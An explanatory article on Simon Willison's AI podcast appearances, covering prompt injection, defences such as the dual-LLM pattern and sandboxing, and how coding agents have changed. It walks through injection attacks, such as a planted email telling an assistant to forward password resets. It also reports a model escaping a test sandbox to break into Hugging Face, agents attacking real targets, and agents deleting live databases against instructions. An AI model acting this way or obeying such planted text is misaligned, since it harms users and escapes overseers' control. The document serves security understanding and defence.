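# Simon Willison's podcast and interview appearances on AI

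## Who is Simon Willison, and where has he talked about AI?

Simon Willison is an independent British software developer who writes open source software and has blogged since 2002. He co-created Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. He also created Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and LLM, a command-line tool for working with language models. In September 2022 he coined the term "prompt injection" for an attack in which an AI application treats text it reads, such as an email or a web page, as instructions. He has been a frequent guest on podcasts about AI since then.

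A few terms come up in most of these conversations. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, including code, in reply to a prompt. Willison's tool, also called LLM, is a program for running these models. An agent is an LLM system that takes actions with tools, usually in a loop, though Willison has long complained that people define the word differently. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, whether or not its licence counts as open source. A local model runs on the user's own computer.

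Before he worked on AI, Willison spent a year as a paid intern at a local newspaper in Kansas, where he worked with the developer Adrian Holovaty and where Django began. "We thought we were building a content management system," Willison said, as quoted in his *Highlights from my appearance on the Data Renegades podcast* (2025). According to AI Engineer's *Simon Willison*, a conference biography, the paper was the Lawrence Journal-World, and he later worked at Yahoo and The Guardian. In 2010 he co-founded a startup, Lanyrd, which Eventbrite acquired. He was an engineering director at Eventbrite before going independent.

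Datasette came out of the same interest in data and reporting. Willison realized in the shower that cheap "serverless" hosting, which could not run an ordinary database, could serve a read-only one if the whole database was packaged with the program as a file. His usual example of a user is a newspaper that has just obtained 50,000 police reports and wants to put them online. He gave it in March 2023 in The Changelog's *LLMs break the internet*, where he also told the hosts that nobody paid him a salary. He said he wanted to be working on Datasette, but AI was "fascinatingly impossible to tear myself away from." A week earlier he had found a way to do both by building a plugin that let ChatGPT turn questions in English into database queries.

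Willison is independent, with some qualifications that he lists in *About me*. OpenAI is the only company selling LLMs that has paid him, for his time at a preview of GPT-5 that it used in a video. Such companies often show him unreleased products, under embargo or a confidentiality agreement, and give him free credits. He also works one day a week for Prime Radiant, an applied AI research lab, and consults for other firms. His blog has carried sponsors' messages since February 2026. These ties don't make him a spokesman for anyone, but he does depend on the goodwill of some of the companies he discusses for early access to their models.

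### The appearances

Willison tags his blog posts about his podcast appearances, and *30 posts tagged “podcast-appearances”* lists them. The oldest is from 2018 and is about Datasette. The first about AI is from 17 September 2022, when Willison (2022) announced an episode of The Changelog about the image generator Stable Diffusion, AI ethics "and a little bit about prompt injection attacks too."

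By the end of November 2026, Willison's "podcast-appearances" tag had 42 posts. This isn't a count of episodes, because some shows got two or more posts and his announcements of two prediction shows, in January 2025 and January 2026, lack the tag. The table draws mainly on his later list, *40 posts tagged “podcast-appearances”*.

| Date | Show | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2022 | The Changelog | Adam Stacoviak, Jerod Santo | Stable Diffusion, AI ethics, prompt injection |
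| April 2023 | The Changelog | Adam Stacoviak, Jerod Santo | ChatGPT, plugins, coding with LLMs |
| May 2023 | Latent Space | swyx | Leaked Google memo on open source LLMs |
| 2023 | Rooftop Ruby | Collin Donnell, Joel Drapper | LLMs in general |
| Nov 2023 | Latent Space | swyx and a panel | New products from OpenAI's developer day |
| Nov–Dec 2023 | Newsroom Robots | Nikita Roy | OpenAI's board, LLMs in journalism |
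| Dec 2023 | RedMonk Conversation | Kate Holterhoff | Prompt injection |
| Jan 2024 | Oxide and Friends | Bryan Cantrill, Adam Leventhal | Open source LLMs |
| Sept 2024 | Software Misadventures | Ronak Nathani, Guang Yang | Working with LLMs, jobs, blogging |
| Sept 2024 | TWIML | Sam Charrington | His own use of LLMs for code |
| Sept 2024 | The Pragmatic Engineer | Gergely Orosz | AI coding tools and engineers' resistance to them |
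| Jan 2025 | Oxide and Friends | Bryan Cantrill, Adam Leventhal | Predictions for one, three and six years |
| July 2025 | Generationship | Rachel Chalmers | Learning in public, prompt injection |
| Aug 2025 | Talking Postgres | Claire Giordano | AI for data engineers |
| Aug 2025 | Screaming in the Cloud | Corey Quinn | AI security |
| Nov 2025 | Data Renegades | CL Kao, Dori Wilson | Data journalism, coding agents |
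| Jan 2026 | Oxide and Friends | Bryan Cantrill, Adam Leventhal | Predictions again, with a review of old ones |
| April 2026 | Lenny's Podcast | Lenny Rachitsky | Coding agents and the software profession |
| 2026 | High Leverage | Joseph Ruscio | AI coding tools |
| July 2026 | Oxide and Friends | Bryan Cantrill, Adam Leventhal | Open-weight models, accidental cyberattacks |
| Nov 2026 | Lenny's Podcast | Lenny Rachitsky | A year of coding agents, predictions for 2027 |

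Most of these hosts work in software or make shows for people who do. Willison has reached other audiences through press interviews, which he collects in *9 posts tagged “interviews”*. Thomas Claburn of The Register, a technology news site, interviewed him about prompt injection in April 2023 and about copyright, programming and security in January 2024. Natasha Zouves of the television channel NewsNation interviewed him live in 2023 about why Microsoft's Bing chatbot was misbehaving, and talked to him again in 2025 about AI and jobs.

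The newest conversation is Willison's second with Rachitsky, recorded on 16 November 2026 and published on the 29th. It matters for reading all the earlier ones because *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (Rachitsky, 2026) lists among its topics why Willison now thinks prompt injection "may be solved", in Rachitsky's wording, which he had thought impossible. Willison's own post about the episode, *Lenny’s Podcast* (Willison, 2026), labels the same part of the conversation "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen", after the space shuttle accident to which he had compared an AI security failure he expected.

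### From audio to blog post

Willison reuses recordings of his appearances as source material because speech-to-text software has made this easy. His usual tool is MacWhisper, a Mac application built around Whisper, the speech recognition model that OpenAI released for anyone to run.

Willison's January 2024 appearance on Oxide and Friends, the weekly show of the server maker Oxide, is an early example. The episode page for *Open Source LLMs with Simon Willison* (2024) links to his follow-up post explaining how he used MacWhisper for the transcript and Anthropic's model Claude to pull out some favourite quotations.

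Eight months later, Willison (2024) chose the excerpts himself for *Notes from my appearance on the Software Misadventures Podcast*. He ran the video through MacWhisper and picked out the passages he liked best, "trying to focus on things I haven't written about previously on this blog." The notes are therefore a deliberately selective record of the episode, favouring new remarks over arguments he often repeats. They also leave things out. A listener's *Notes from Simon Willison's Interview on Software Misadventures* has a section on plugins as a form of open source, a subject with no heading in Willison's version. He also joins passages from different parts of the conversation. Under a heading about jobs, he follows one answer with another from 92 minutes in, marking the cut with a bracketed time.

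By November 2025, Claude was selecting most of the material for Willison's podcast notes. For the Data Renegades episode, he pasted in the time-coded transcript and asked for the quotations that best showed the themes or put something in a "spicy way". In a second prompt he asked for a list of key topics with times and for links he might add, and in a third for a quotation to go with each topic. He lightly tidied the resulting forty or so entries and published them "almost verbatim", along with the prompts and the full exchange with Claude.

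Willison checked his facts and corrected two errors in the notes, though both remain in the audio. On air he had guessed that captioning 70,000 of his photographs with Google's cheapest model would cost "like $13 or something". The notes give the cost as 173.25 cents, less than a seventh of his guess. He had also said he believed the Baltimore Banner, a nonprofit newsroom, was almost breaking even on subscriptions. In the notes, that quotation includes a bracketed "correction, not yet".

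The amount he publishes about each appearance varies widely. His post on Rooftop Ruby runs to 15,489 words, the length of a full transcript, while his post on the Real Python podcast has 464. For the November 2026 episode, he published one long quotation and a "Claude-assisted index" of nineteen other topics, each linked to its moment in the video. Those links are the most useful part of his method for readers, who can go straight from an edited sentence to the recording.

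### What the recordings are good for

Willison says things in conversation that he might not write in a blog post. When he told The Changelog's hosts in 2023 about his new ChatGPT plugin, they teased him by asking whether he had written it. "Almost. Not quite," he said, explaining that ChatGPT had produced the formal description of the interface, which was about half of the plugin. On Software Misadventures, while discussing how skills wither through disuse, he said that for the extra productivity he was "willing to pay with a little bit of my soul." He also included that remark on his blog.

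Hosts also check his past forecasts. In September 2022 he predicted AI-generated 3D worlds within six months and search engines with language models within two years. The Changelog's hosts brought up both predictions on his next visit. The search engines had arrived and the 3D worlds had not, so he conceded that he had got them "the wrong way around", and the hosts gave him half marks. The hosts of Oxide and Friends review predictions with him every year. In January 2026 Willison said his biggest miss was predicting that a film made partly with generative AI would win an Oscar, because one had already won before he made the forecast. He remembered it as a three-year prediction, but Leventhal corrected him that it was a six-year one.

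That episode also shows how much his tone can differ between writing and speech. On the morning of the recording he wrote on his blog that, with hindsight, he "did very badly" the year before. That afternoon Cantrill told him he was being hard on himself and pointed to a forecast about agents. Willison said he felt "pretty good about that one", then added that part of it was wrong. The two assessments aren't interchangeable, because the blog post is harsher and covers all his forecasts, while the spoken answer was to a friendly host about only one.

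Interviews also date quickly. The July 2026 Oxide episode covered a week of news about open-weight models. Within days, Willison (2026), in *Oxide and Friends*, called it "already out-of-date" because a new DeepSeek model and a security incident at Anthropic came after the recording. Clips cause a different problem because they leave out most of the conversation. Rachitsky's team posted a 48-second clip of his first conversation with Willison on Twitter, where it drew more than 1.1 million views. Willison pointed out that the full version lasted an hour and 40 minutes.

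Most of the transcripts are machine-made, and names are especially prone to errors. These examples are harmless because anyone can spot them. In the Oxide and Friends transcript, Cantrill introduces "Simon Wilson". The Screaming in the Cloud transcript misspells the host's name as "Cory Quinn" and calls Willison the founder of "Dataset". The Changelog's transcript renders Datasette as "data set", "datasets" and "dataset", so Willison seems to announce that he is building a project called data set.

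Fluent transcription errors are worse. In the summer of 2026, producers at The Pulse, a public radio show in Philadelphia, noticed that their transcription software was inserting the writer Aaron Ross Powell's full name into silences in conversations that had nothing to do with him. In *I Am Somehow the Ghost in NPR's Machine*, Powell (2026) reports that the tool runs on a version of Whisper and that nobody could work out the cause. He knows of no other Whisper application that does this. Nothing suggests that Willison's transcripts contain invented words of that kind, but Willison relies on the same family of software.

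In March 2025, Willison worried that newer transcription systems built on LLMs might follow a spoken sentence that sounded like an instruction and leave it out of the transcript. Prompt injection relies on the same confusion of data with commands. For sensitive work, he suggested staying with Whisper or something like it.

Some errors in the transcripts were made by the speakers, so better transcription software would not catch them. On the January 2026 Oxide episode, Cantrill recalled that the term "prompt injection" was still new when Willison first visited, two years before. The transcript gives the next words, "Like six", to Willison and the rest, "months prior", to Cantrill, who repeats it. Whoever began the sentence, neither of them objected to it. But the gap was about sixteen months, because Willison discussed prompt injection on The Changelog in September 2022 and first visited Oxide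 on 15 January 2024. The Changelog's page for its episode links to his post "Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3", and the dates on his blog confirm the timing.

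## Why does he say prompt injection is still unsolved?

From September 2022 until at least the summer of 2026, Willison said that nobody had found a fix for prompt injection that he would trust with private data. The topic list for his November 2026 conversation with Rachitsky suggests he may have changed his mind since. His earlier answer still matters because it describes what a real fix would have to do.

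### One stream of text

Willison usually illustrates prompt injection with a translation app. The developer writes an instruction to translate the following English into French, adds whatever the user typed, and sends both to the model. If the user types that they've changed their mind and want a poem about a pirate, the model writes the poem. When Willison gave this example to Kate Holterhoff of the analyst firm RedMonk in December 2023, he called it "initially kind of funny" but said it could become a serious vulnerability, depending on the application. He had explained the flaw on Newsroom Robots shortly before, and turned that part of the transcript into a post, "Prompt injection explained, November 2023 edition".

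Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. In Heavybit's *Ep. #39, Simon Willison*, the Generationship episode recorded in May 2025, he admitted that the name had confused people who didn't know about SQL injection. They took it to mean putting any bad text into a model. The analogy also fails on the most important point, which is how to stop the attack. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but a language model receives everything as one sequence. Developers can label where each part came from, but the model follows those labels only because it has been trained to, and it sometimes fails to do so.

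In June 2026, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison wrote about research that suggests why prompt injection is still unsolved. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that models judge where a passage came from largely by its style, which they give more weight than the labels marking its source. When the researchers reworded hostile text that imitated a model's own reasoning, keeping the meaning but removing the style, its average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

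Willison's most frequent example is Marvin, an email assistant he would like to have. Suppose he asks Marvin to summarise this morning's mail. Marvin fetches ten messages, and the program adds their text to the model's input after Willison's request. One message, from a stranger, asks Marvin by name to find any password reset emails, forward them to the stranger and delete the evidence. If the model treats this as a request from its owner, it uses the same search and send functions that it would use for him, so the stranger doesn't need to break into anything.

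By 2025 Willison was calling the conditions for this kind of theft the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. If Marvin has no access to private mail, it has nothing to hand over even if it obeys the stranger. If it reads only notes Willison wrote, it never sees the stranger's message. If it can't send anything or contact an outside server, the message may still spoil the summary, but the passwords won't leak. An email assistant is useless without private mail, and strangers can always write to it, so the practical choice is to block its ability to send data out, which Willison called "by far the easiest leg to restrict" in June 2026.

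Blocking data leaks is still harder than it sounds. A chatbot that displays images from other websites can leak data when the browser fetches them. Willison told Holterhoff that Google had closed a hole like this in its Bard chatbot, while OpenAI had said that a similar one in ChatGPT wasn't an issue. He also had no answer to attacks in which an assistant shows its owner a fake error message that gets them to paste the data into an attacker's website. The trifecta only describes data theft, but a tricked agent that can delete files can do a lot of damage without sending data anywhere.

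### Why 99% wasn't good enough

Many of the replies Willison heard in 2023 were about jailbreaking, which is a different problem. AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making a bomb, and a jailbreak is a trick for getting round the refusal. He told Holterhoff that a successful jailbreak mostly causes embarrassment, since a determined person could find the information elsewhere, though that was easier to say of the models of 2023. A successful prompt injection gives someone's private data to a thief. Even people who want a model that will write anything don't want it to forward their email. Meta had just released a set of safety tools called Purple Llama, and Willison complained that its 27-page paper mentioned prompt injection only once and defined it in a way that fitted jailbreaking.

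He also objected to using AI to detect the attacks. On Generationship he supposed that a very good filter might catch 98% of them, and said the rest would "steal all of my passwords". Even a low success rate is enough if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 63% for a hundred attempts and over 99% for five hundred. Real attackers do better than this because they learn from failures and share what works. Willison wanted a vendor to provide its source code, its training material and a mathematical proof that no attack could get through.

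This is a very high standard. Banks tolerate some card fraud, and few people would demand proof that their spam filter works. But banks can reverse a fraudulent payment, whereas nobody can undo the theft of an email once the thief has read it. So the success rate alone doesn't settle the argument. It also matters how many attempts an attacker gets and how much harm one success would do.

In Oxide and Friends (2025), recorded that January, Willison cited models' gullibility in predicting that AI agents would flop. A friend of his had tested a version of Anthropic's Claude that could operate a computer. The friend made a web page telling visitors to download and run a program, and Claude did so, which added the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Willison said people at the AI labs always told him they would get better at this through training, which he called a "cop-out"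 answer (the transcript has "top out", almost certainly an error). Steve Klabnik, another guest, pointed out that training people to resist phishing hadn't worked either.

By mid-2026, "cop-out" looked too harsh. Fernando Irarrázaval had invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules about email, and all of the about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison wrote that this matched his own experience and that the labs' training seemed to make attacks much harder. He still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

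In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode a separate AI model reviews each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's best argument was that auto mode blocks dangerous commands more often than people do. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers swapped one routine permission request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection directly, and none of its 720 attempts against the newest models succeeded. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" all day, but he wanted more independent confirmation.

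He had good reason to. At 95% confidence, no successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and none in 6,000 with a rate of up to about 0.05%. Both figures assume that later attackers will be like the ones in the test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues showed how badly that assumption can fail. They attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the original papers for most of the defences had reported rates near zero.

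In late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. Willison later added a correction from a reader, who had noticed that Claude never followed an attacker's instructions. Rehberger had set a trap in the files Claude was handling, so the attack wasn't strictly prompt injection, but it still let an outsider take over an agent that auto mode was supposed to protect.

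Willison had therefore collected much better evidence by September than in 2023, but it was of the same kind. If it persuaded him that prompt injection may be solved, he has accepted less than the proof he asked for on RedMonk. That change could be reasonable, at least for agents whose mistakes people can undo.

### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

Willison advised Holterhoff to assume that an attack will succeed and to limit its "blast radius", or the damage it can do. The obvious way to do this is to have a person approve each action, but he thought people would soon click through the requests without reading them. His own proposal, from 2023, was the dual-LLM pattern.

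It uses two models. The planning model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The reading model handles that text and has no tools. When the user asks for a summary of an email, the reading model writes one, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as "summary 1". The planning model receives only that name and tells the software to show the summary to the user. A hostile email can ruin the summary but can't reach the model that can send mail. On Generationship, Willison called the planning model "quarantined", but his original post uses that name for the reading model.

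Willison never much liked the idea. Developers have to keep track of everything that untrusted text has touched, and they can't build some features at all. He assumed nobody had tried it, until Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) discussed its flaws. One flaw is that a hostile email can't change the plan but can change a value within it, such as the address the assistant sends a document to.

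DeepMind's system, CaMeL, handles this by having the planning model write a short program in a restricted language. The system tracks where each value came from, so it can block a private document from being sent to an address taken from a stranger's email. Willison told Chalmers, the host of Generationship, "I think it would work", though he hadn't yet seen a working version. But somebody has to write the rules about which data may go where. The design also works better for tasks the assistant can plan in advance than for those where it must read something before deciding what to do.

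Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. It limits an unsupervised agent to at most two of these: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. This is close to the lethal trifecta, but it also counts actions such as deleting a database. An agent that needs all three has to involve a person, which brings back the problem of people approving things without looking. Even two can be too many, because an agent that reads strangers' messages and can change things may do harm without any private data.

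Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to ChatGPT users in June 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't stop hostile text from reaching the model or distorting an answer. Willison said it looked "really good" because it relies on fixed rules rather than another AI model that an attacker could fool. OpenAI's head of security said the mode wasn't meant for everyone, since users give up some features. Willison concluded that ChatGPT without Lockdown Mode doesn't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

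### The disaster that kept not happening

Willison told Holterhoff in 2023 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet lost money to prompt injection. He thought someone inevitably would, and that people wouldn't take the problem seriously until an attack made headlines. On Screaming in the Cloud, he said he was "very confident" of a headline-grabbing breach within six months.

The episode came out in August 2025, but the six months probably began around the end of May. Willison told Quinn that he had released a new feature of his LLM tool "earlier this week", and on Generationship he dated the same release to the end of May. The forecast period would then have ended around the end of November, or in February 2026 if counted from publication. Willison said there had been no attacks so far because few people had connected AI to anything valuable enough to steal.

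In January 2026 Willison told the hosts of Oxide and Friends that he had been predicting a breach every six months for two and a half years and that it hadn't happened. He repeated this two days later in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026). He also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within the year, which he called another version of his old forecast.

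The comparison comes from Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which borrows its central idea from Diane Vaughan. When an organisation breaks a safety rule and nothing bad happens, it slowly stops treating the rule as important. NASA kept launching shuttles despite known problems, until Challenger was destroyed in 1986. Rehberger thinks AI companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." Willison included himself in the criticism. He said he ran coding agents "practically as root", with full control of his computer, and felt a little safer each time they didn't wipe it.

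This argument is hard to test because a year without a disaster could mean that one is building up or that the danger is smaller than Willison thinks. His deadline and his definition of a disaster are therefore important. When Cantrill asked whether he meant loss of life, Willison said he meant loss of property, money and data, a clarification that isn't in his written version. The worst case would be a worm, a prompt injection that infects a programmer's computer, adds itself to the software packages the programmer publishes, and spreads to everyone who installs them.

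Parts of this did happen in 2026. Adnan Khan found that a hostile title on a bug report could start a chain of attacks on the release process of Cline, a coding agent. Cline was slow to act on his warning, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of the agent, though it only installed another AI agent, OpenClaw. In June, Willison wrote about hackers who had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to attach a new email address to them. The attack made headlines and had real victims, but Willison thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection because the hackers had simply asked. In July, Håkon Måløy demonstrated hidden instructions that could copy themselves from one Word document to another through Microsoft's Copilot. After 144 days to work on the problem, Microsoft still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

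The year produced a poisoned package, a costly act of gullibility and a self-copying attack, but in three unrelated cases. None was a worm spreading in the wild, and none caused losses on the scale that the name Challenger suggests. By November, Willison was also saying that the disaster hadn't happened.

### Does the Hugging Face break-in count?

The biggest AI security story of the year was not caused by prompt injection. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrails for the test. Willison (2026) called the incident "science fiction that happened" in *8 posts tagged “openai-hugging-face-incident”*.

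The model was pursuing a task that OpenAI had set, and no outsider had slipped it an instruction, so none of the defences against prompt injection would have been relevant. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar accident later that month, when agents in its tests targeted real people and organisations. One agent tried prompt injection against other people's coding agents. The institute said the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real harm.

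The Hugging Face break-in arguably still counts. An agent that wrote and ran code caused it, and OpenAI had trusted its test environment too much, the sort of complacency Rehberger describes. Willison was puzzled that OpenAI hadn't noticed the escape. He later suspected that it happened during training, when a company may run thousands of tasks at once and hasn't yet taught the model to hold back, though he admitted he knew little about how such training works in practice.

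But his forecast was about people giving coding agents too much freedom on their own machines, with a prompt injection worm as the worst result. Willison doesn't seem to have counted the break-in as fulfilling the forecast either. On 8 August, more than two weeks after he first wrote about the break-in, he still called the Challenger forecast open and said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year.

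The break-in is more relevant to his other security forecast, about sandboxing. In January 2025 he said on Oxide and Friends that "sandboxing isn't that difficult these days". A year later, on the same show, he predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're going to solve sandboxing". The two remarks don't quite contradict each other, because the first was about a model testing its own code in an isolated environment, as ChatGPT had done since 2023, while the forecast was about safely running any stranger's code on his own devices. He wrote that the technology for this mostly existed but still had to be made easy enough for people to use.

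That hadn't happened by the end of the summer. OpenAI's sandbox had failed to contain its own model, and the security expert Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quoted, said this was surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder than they are. The UK institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, with no network sandbox. Anthropic's new default for Claude Code was an AI reviewer, whereas Willison had asked in March for a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. In August he was still trying to find a productive way to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. At the end of the month he endorsed Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a container or virtual machine and keep passwords and keys out of their reach, all of which users still had to set up themselves.

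## What does he think AI agents and coding tools can do, and how has that changed?

On The Changelog in April 2023, Willison agreed with the usual complaints about LLMs but said the tools were very productive for people who learned their limits. He still holds both views, though he now trusts the tools with far more than he did then.

On Software Misadventures in September 2024, he compared an LLM to an over-confident intern who has memorised the documentation for every programming language and always believes they are right. The person in charge can send the work back as often as necessary without feeling guilty.

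The comparison explains how he could find the tools useful while thinking little of their code. In January 2026 Willison wrote that calling LLM code garbage had been "entirely correct" in 2023 and stayed true for most of 2024. A bad first draft can still save time if the person reading it spots the mistakes quickly, but not everyone can. Willison (2024) called many engineers' reasons for resisting AI coding tools "very legitimate" in *AI tools for software engineers, but without the hype*, an episode of The Pragmatic Engineer.

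He applies the same idea to journalism. On Oxide and Friends in January 2025, he imagined an LLM reading 10,000 pages of police abuse reports and picking out the important details. "It doesn't give you the story, but it gives you the leads," he said, and a reporter would then investigate the most promising ones. That investigation protects readers from details the model invents, because the reporter would find no evidence for them. It doesn't catch reports the model wrongly passes over, since nobody goes back to look at them.

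In his highlights from Lenny's Podcast, Willison (2026) argues that journalists are better prepared for AI than most other professionals because people lie to them all the time, so they can treat the model as one more unreliable source. He said on Data Renegades that newsrooms also have a second data reporter audit the numbers before a story goes out. Lawyers have done much worse, and by April 2026 a database of court cases involving material made up by AI had 1,228 entries.

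### The agents he expected to flop

Willison wrote in his review of 2024, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, that agents still hadn't really happened. A week later he told Oxide and Friends that agents would be "a complete flop" in 2025 as well, and that lots of people would lose money on them.

Willison first specified which agents he meant, because he considered the word a "completely information free term" that people used while assuming everyone else shared their definition. His forecast was about what he called the "travel agent" version, a digital personal assistant like the one in the film *Her*, which acts and spends money on its owner's behalf. His main objection was that models are too gullible to trust with a bank account. Cantrill added that booking a flight himself took only about four minutes.

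Willison made an exception for research assistants, which search the web for a long time and answer with citations. He had asked Google's Deep Research where the most California brown pelicans gather. Its answer listed his own town, Half Moon Bay, as having the second-largest roost and cited a bird group's 2009 survey. He expected these tools to get "really, really good" within the year.

Coding agents came up only because another guest, Mike Cafarella, raised them. (The transcript prints Cafarella's lines under Adam Leventhal's name.) Cafarella agreed that the strong version of agents was ludicrous but predicted that a weak version would last, one that would write code, run an automatic check, and try again if the check failed. Willison said he believed in the weak version. ChatGPT already worked this way, and he thought the pattern was "pretty safe" for any problem with automated feedback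 where a mistake wouldn't cost the user a fortune.

A year later, back on Oxide and Friends, he graded his predictions. He said he had been wrong that 2025 wouldn't be the year of agents, because it "kind of was", but that he had "nailed" the distinction between agents that replace people, which hadn't arrived, and agents for coding and research, which had. This is a little generous, because he had forecast only the research agents. Cafarella had forecast the coding agents, which Willison had described as already working. Willison had given no hint that they would soon do most of his own programming.

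He also had a new explanation for why coding agents work so well, that "code is reversible". He said that without a way to undo mistakes, "everything goes to pieces." Programmers keep their work in Git, which records every version of a file, so they can go back to the last good one.

But coding agents can do more than edit files. Willison pointed out that Claude Code can do anything a person can automate by typing commands, which makes it a general-purpose agent. Git can't undo the effects of some of those commands, and Cantrill recalled agents deleting companies' live databases after being told in writing not to touch them. So whether an agent is safe by Willison's test depends on what its owner connects it to. His later definition of an agent, "An LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (as given in a reader's analysis of his annual review, *2025*), covers both the harmless cases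 and the dangerous ones.

The assistants he had dismissed also became popular soon after his deadline. Hundreds of thousands of people set up OpenClaw, a personal agent that was hard to install and had serious security problems. Willison took this as proof that people want a digital assistant badly enough to overlook the risks. His forecast was right about 2025, and his objection that such assistants are gullible still applied to OpenClaw, but that didn't stop people from using it.

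### November 2025

Willison dates the biggest change in his own work to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. (In January 2026 he instead named GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December.) He thought each was only a little better than the model before it. But coding agents went from needing close attention to writing code he could expect to work "9 out of 10 times", as he put it on High Leverage, in Heavybit's *The AI Coding Paradigm Shift with Simon Willison*.

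Willison attributes this to Anthropic and OpenAI spending 2025 training their models on code. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model is rewarded if the program works. A company can do this on thousands of machines at once. By contrast, he said, testing a legal argument could mean waiting six months for a trial. He calls programmers a "bellwether" for other office workers, but he is unsure how far the success of coding agents will spread, because there is no quick way to test whether an essay or a lawsuit works.

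By January 2026, Willison was typing less than a tenth of his code. In April, in Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union* (2026), he put the share he didn't type at "probably 95%" and said that six months earlier he would have thought a ban on typing code was crazy. The newsletter's summary of the episode misapplies that figure, saying he writes 95% of his code from his phone. He said he wrote "so much" of his code there, but didn't give a percentage.

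Rachitsky's team also made one of Willison's forecasts sound more certain than it was. Rachitsky asked when half of the world's engineers would have AI write all their code. Willison changed "all" to 95%, said it was hard to judge worldwide because European programmers seemed more sceptical than Americans, and concluded that "it could happen by the end of this year." The chapter title drops the "could" and presents this as a prediction for the end of 2026. Willison said he expected something much weaker, that it would "not be uncommon" for an engineer to say AI wrote almost all of their code.

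He also became less patient with doubters. He had called engineers' resistance legitimate, but sixteen months later he wrote that anyone still arguing that LLMs write useless code was damaging their own credibility. He predicted that the code's quality would become undeniable during 2026. In September, he judged in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) that "we're there now" and called his AI predictions for the year "pretty unambitious".

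His latest account adds two more turning points. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) places the second in June and July, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He now uses "Fable class" for models that can solve a problem by brute force if given a goal and the right tools. For example, he gave two such models, one after the other, access to five microphones to find the source of an annoying beep in a room full of boxes, and they located it to within about 40 centimetres.

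The third turning point was in 3D modelling and games. In a talk in late September, Willison reassured programmers that designing a fun game still seemed to need a human. Within a month, he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his dull strategy game "a LOT more fun". It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

He hasn't decided whether Claude Fable 5.2 is a fourth. He put out eight releases of his two main projects in three weeks with its help, and he says it can build any software he can imagine and describe clearly. He doesn't expect to ever go back to typing most of his code.

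### Code that nobody reads

Willison distinguishes between vibe coding and agentic engineering. Vibe coding, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named in 2025, means having a model write code and using it without looking at it. Agentic engineering is Willison's term for professional work with coding agents, in which an experienced engineer stays responsible for security, speed and maintenance. He is happy for anyone to vibe code a tool if they are the only person its bugs can hurt, but he calls it "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software for other people.

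On Lenny's Podcast he described StrongDM, a company that seemed to break this rule on purpose. It sells software that controls which employees can use which systems. In 2025 it stopped letting its engineers write code and then stopped having them read it. People call this a "dark factory", after factories so automated they can run with the lights off.

StrongDM tested its code instead of reading it. It had agents play employees who asked for access to various systems all day and night, which Willison believed cost $10,000 a day. Real services such as the chat program Slack limit how many requests a customer can send, so the company had its coding agents build imitations from the published documentation. Willison found this fascinating but noted that software can pass tests like these and still be insecure. An attacker looks for ways to gain access that the tests' designers didn't think of.

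A few weeks later, on High Leverage, he admitted that he had stopped reading some of his own production code. If he asked Claude Code for a simple, familiar component with tests and documentation, he knew it would get it right. He felt guilty about this, and compared it to his time as an engineering manager, when he used other teams' software without reading it and investigated only if something broke. He acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, which is that a human team cares about its reputation, while Claude Code "does not have a professional reputation". He also has to decide again how far to trust each new model.

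In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) says he suddenly realised this when the podcast's host, Joseph Ruscio, raised the distinction between the two. The post adds a worry he hadn't voiced in that part of the conversation, that each time a model writes correct code that he hasn't read, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. He warns about the same habit in security.

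The two practices still differ, but less than he used to claim. He reads anything related to security, and he relies on 25 years of experience to recognise it. A beginner who vibe codes an app for customers can't make that judgement. The method therefore depends on Willison being right about which code is safe to ignore, and he won't find out about every mistake.

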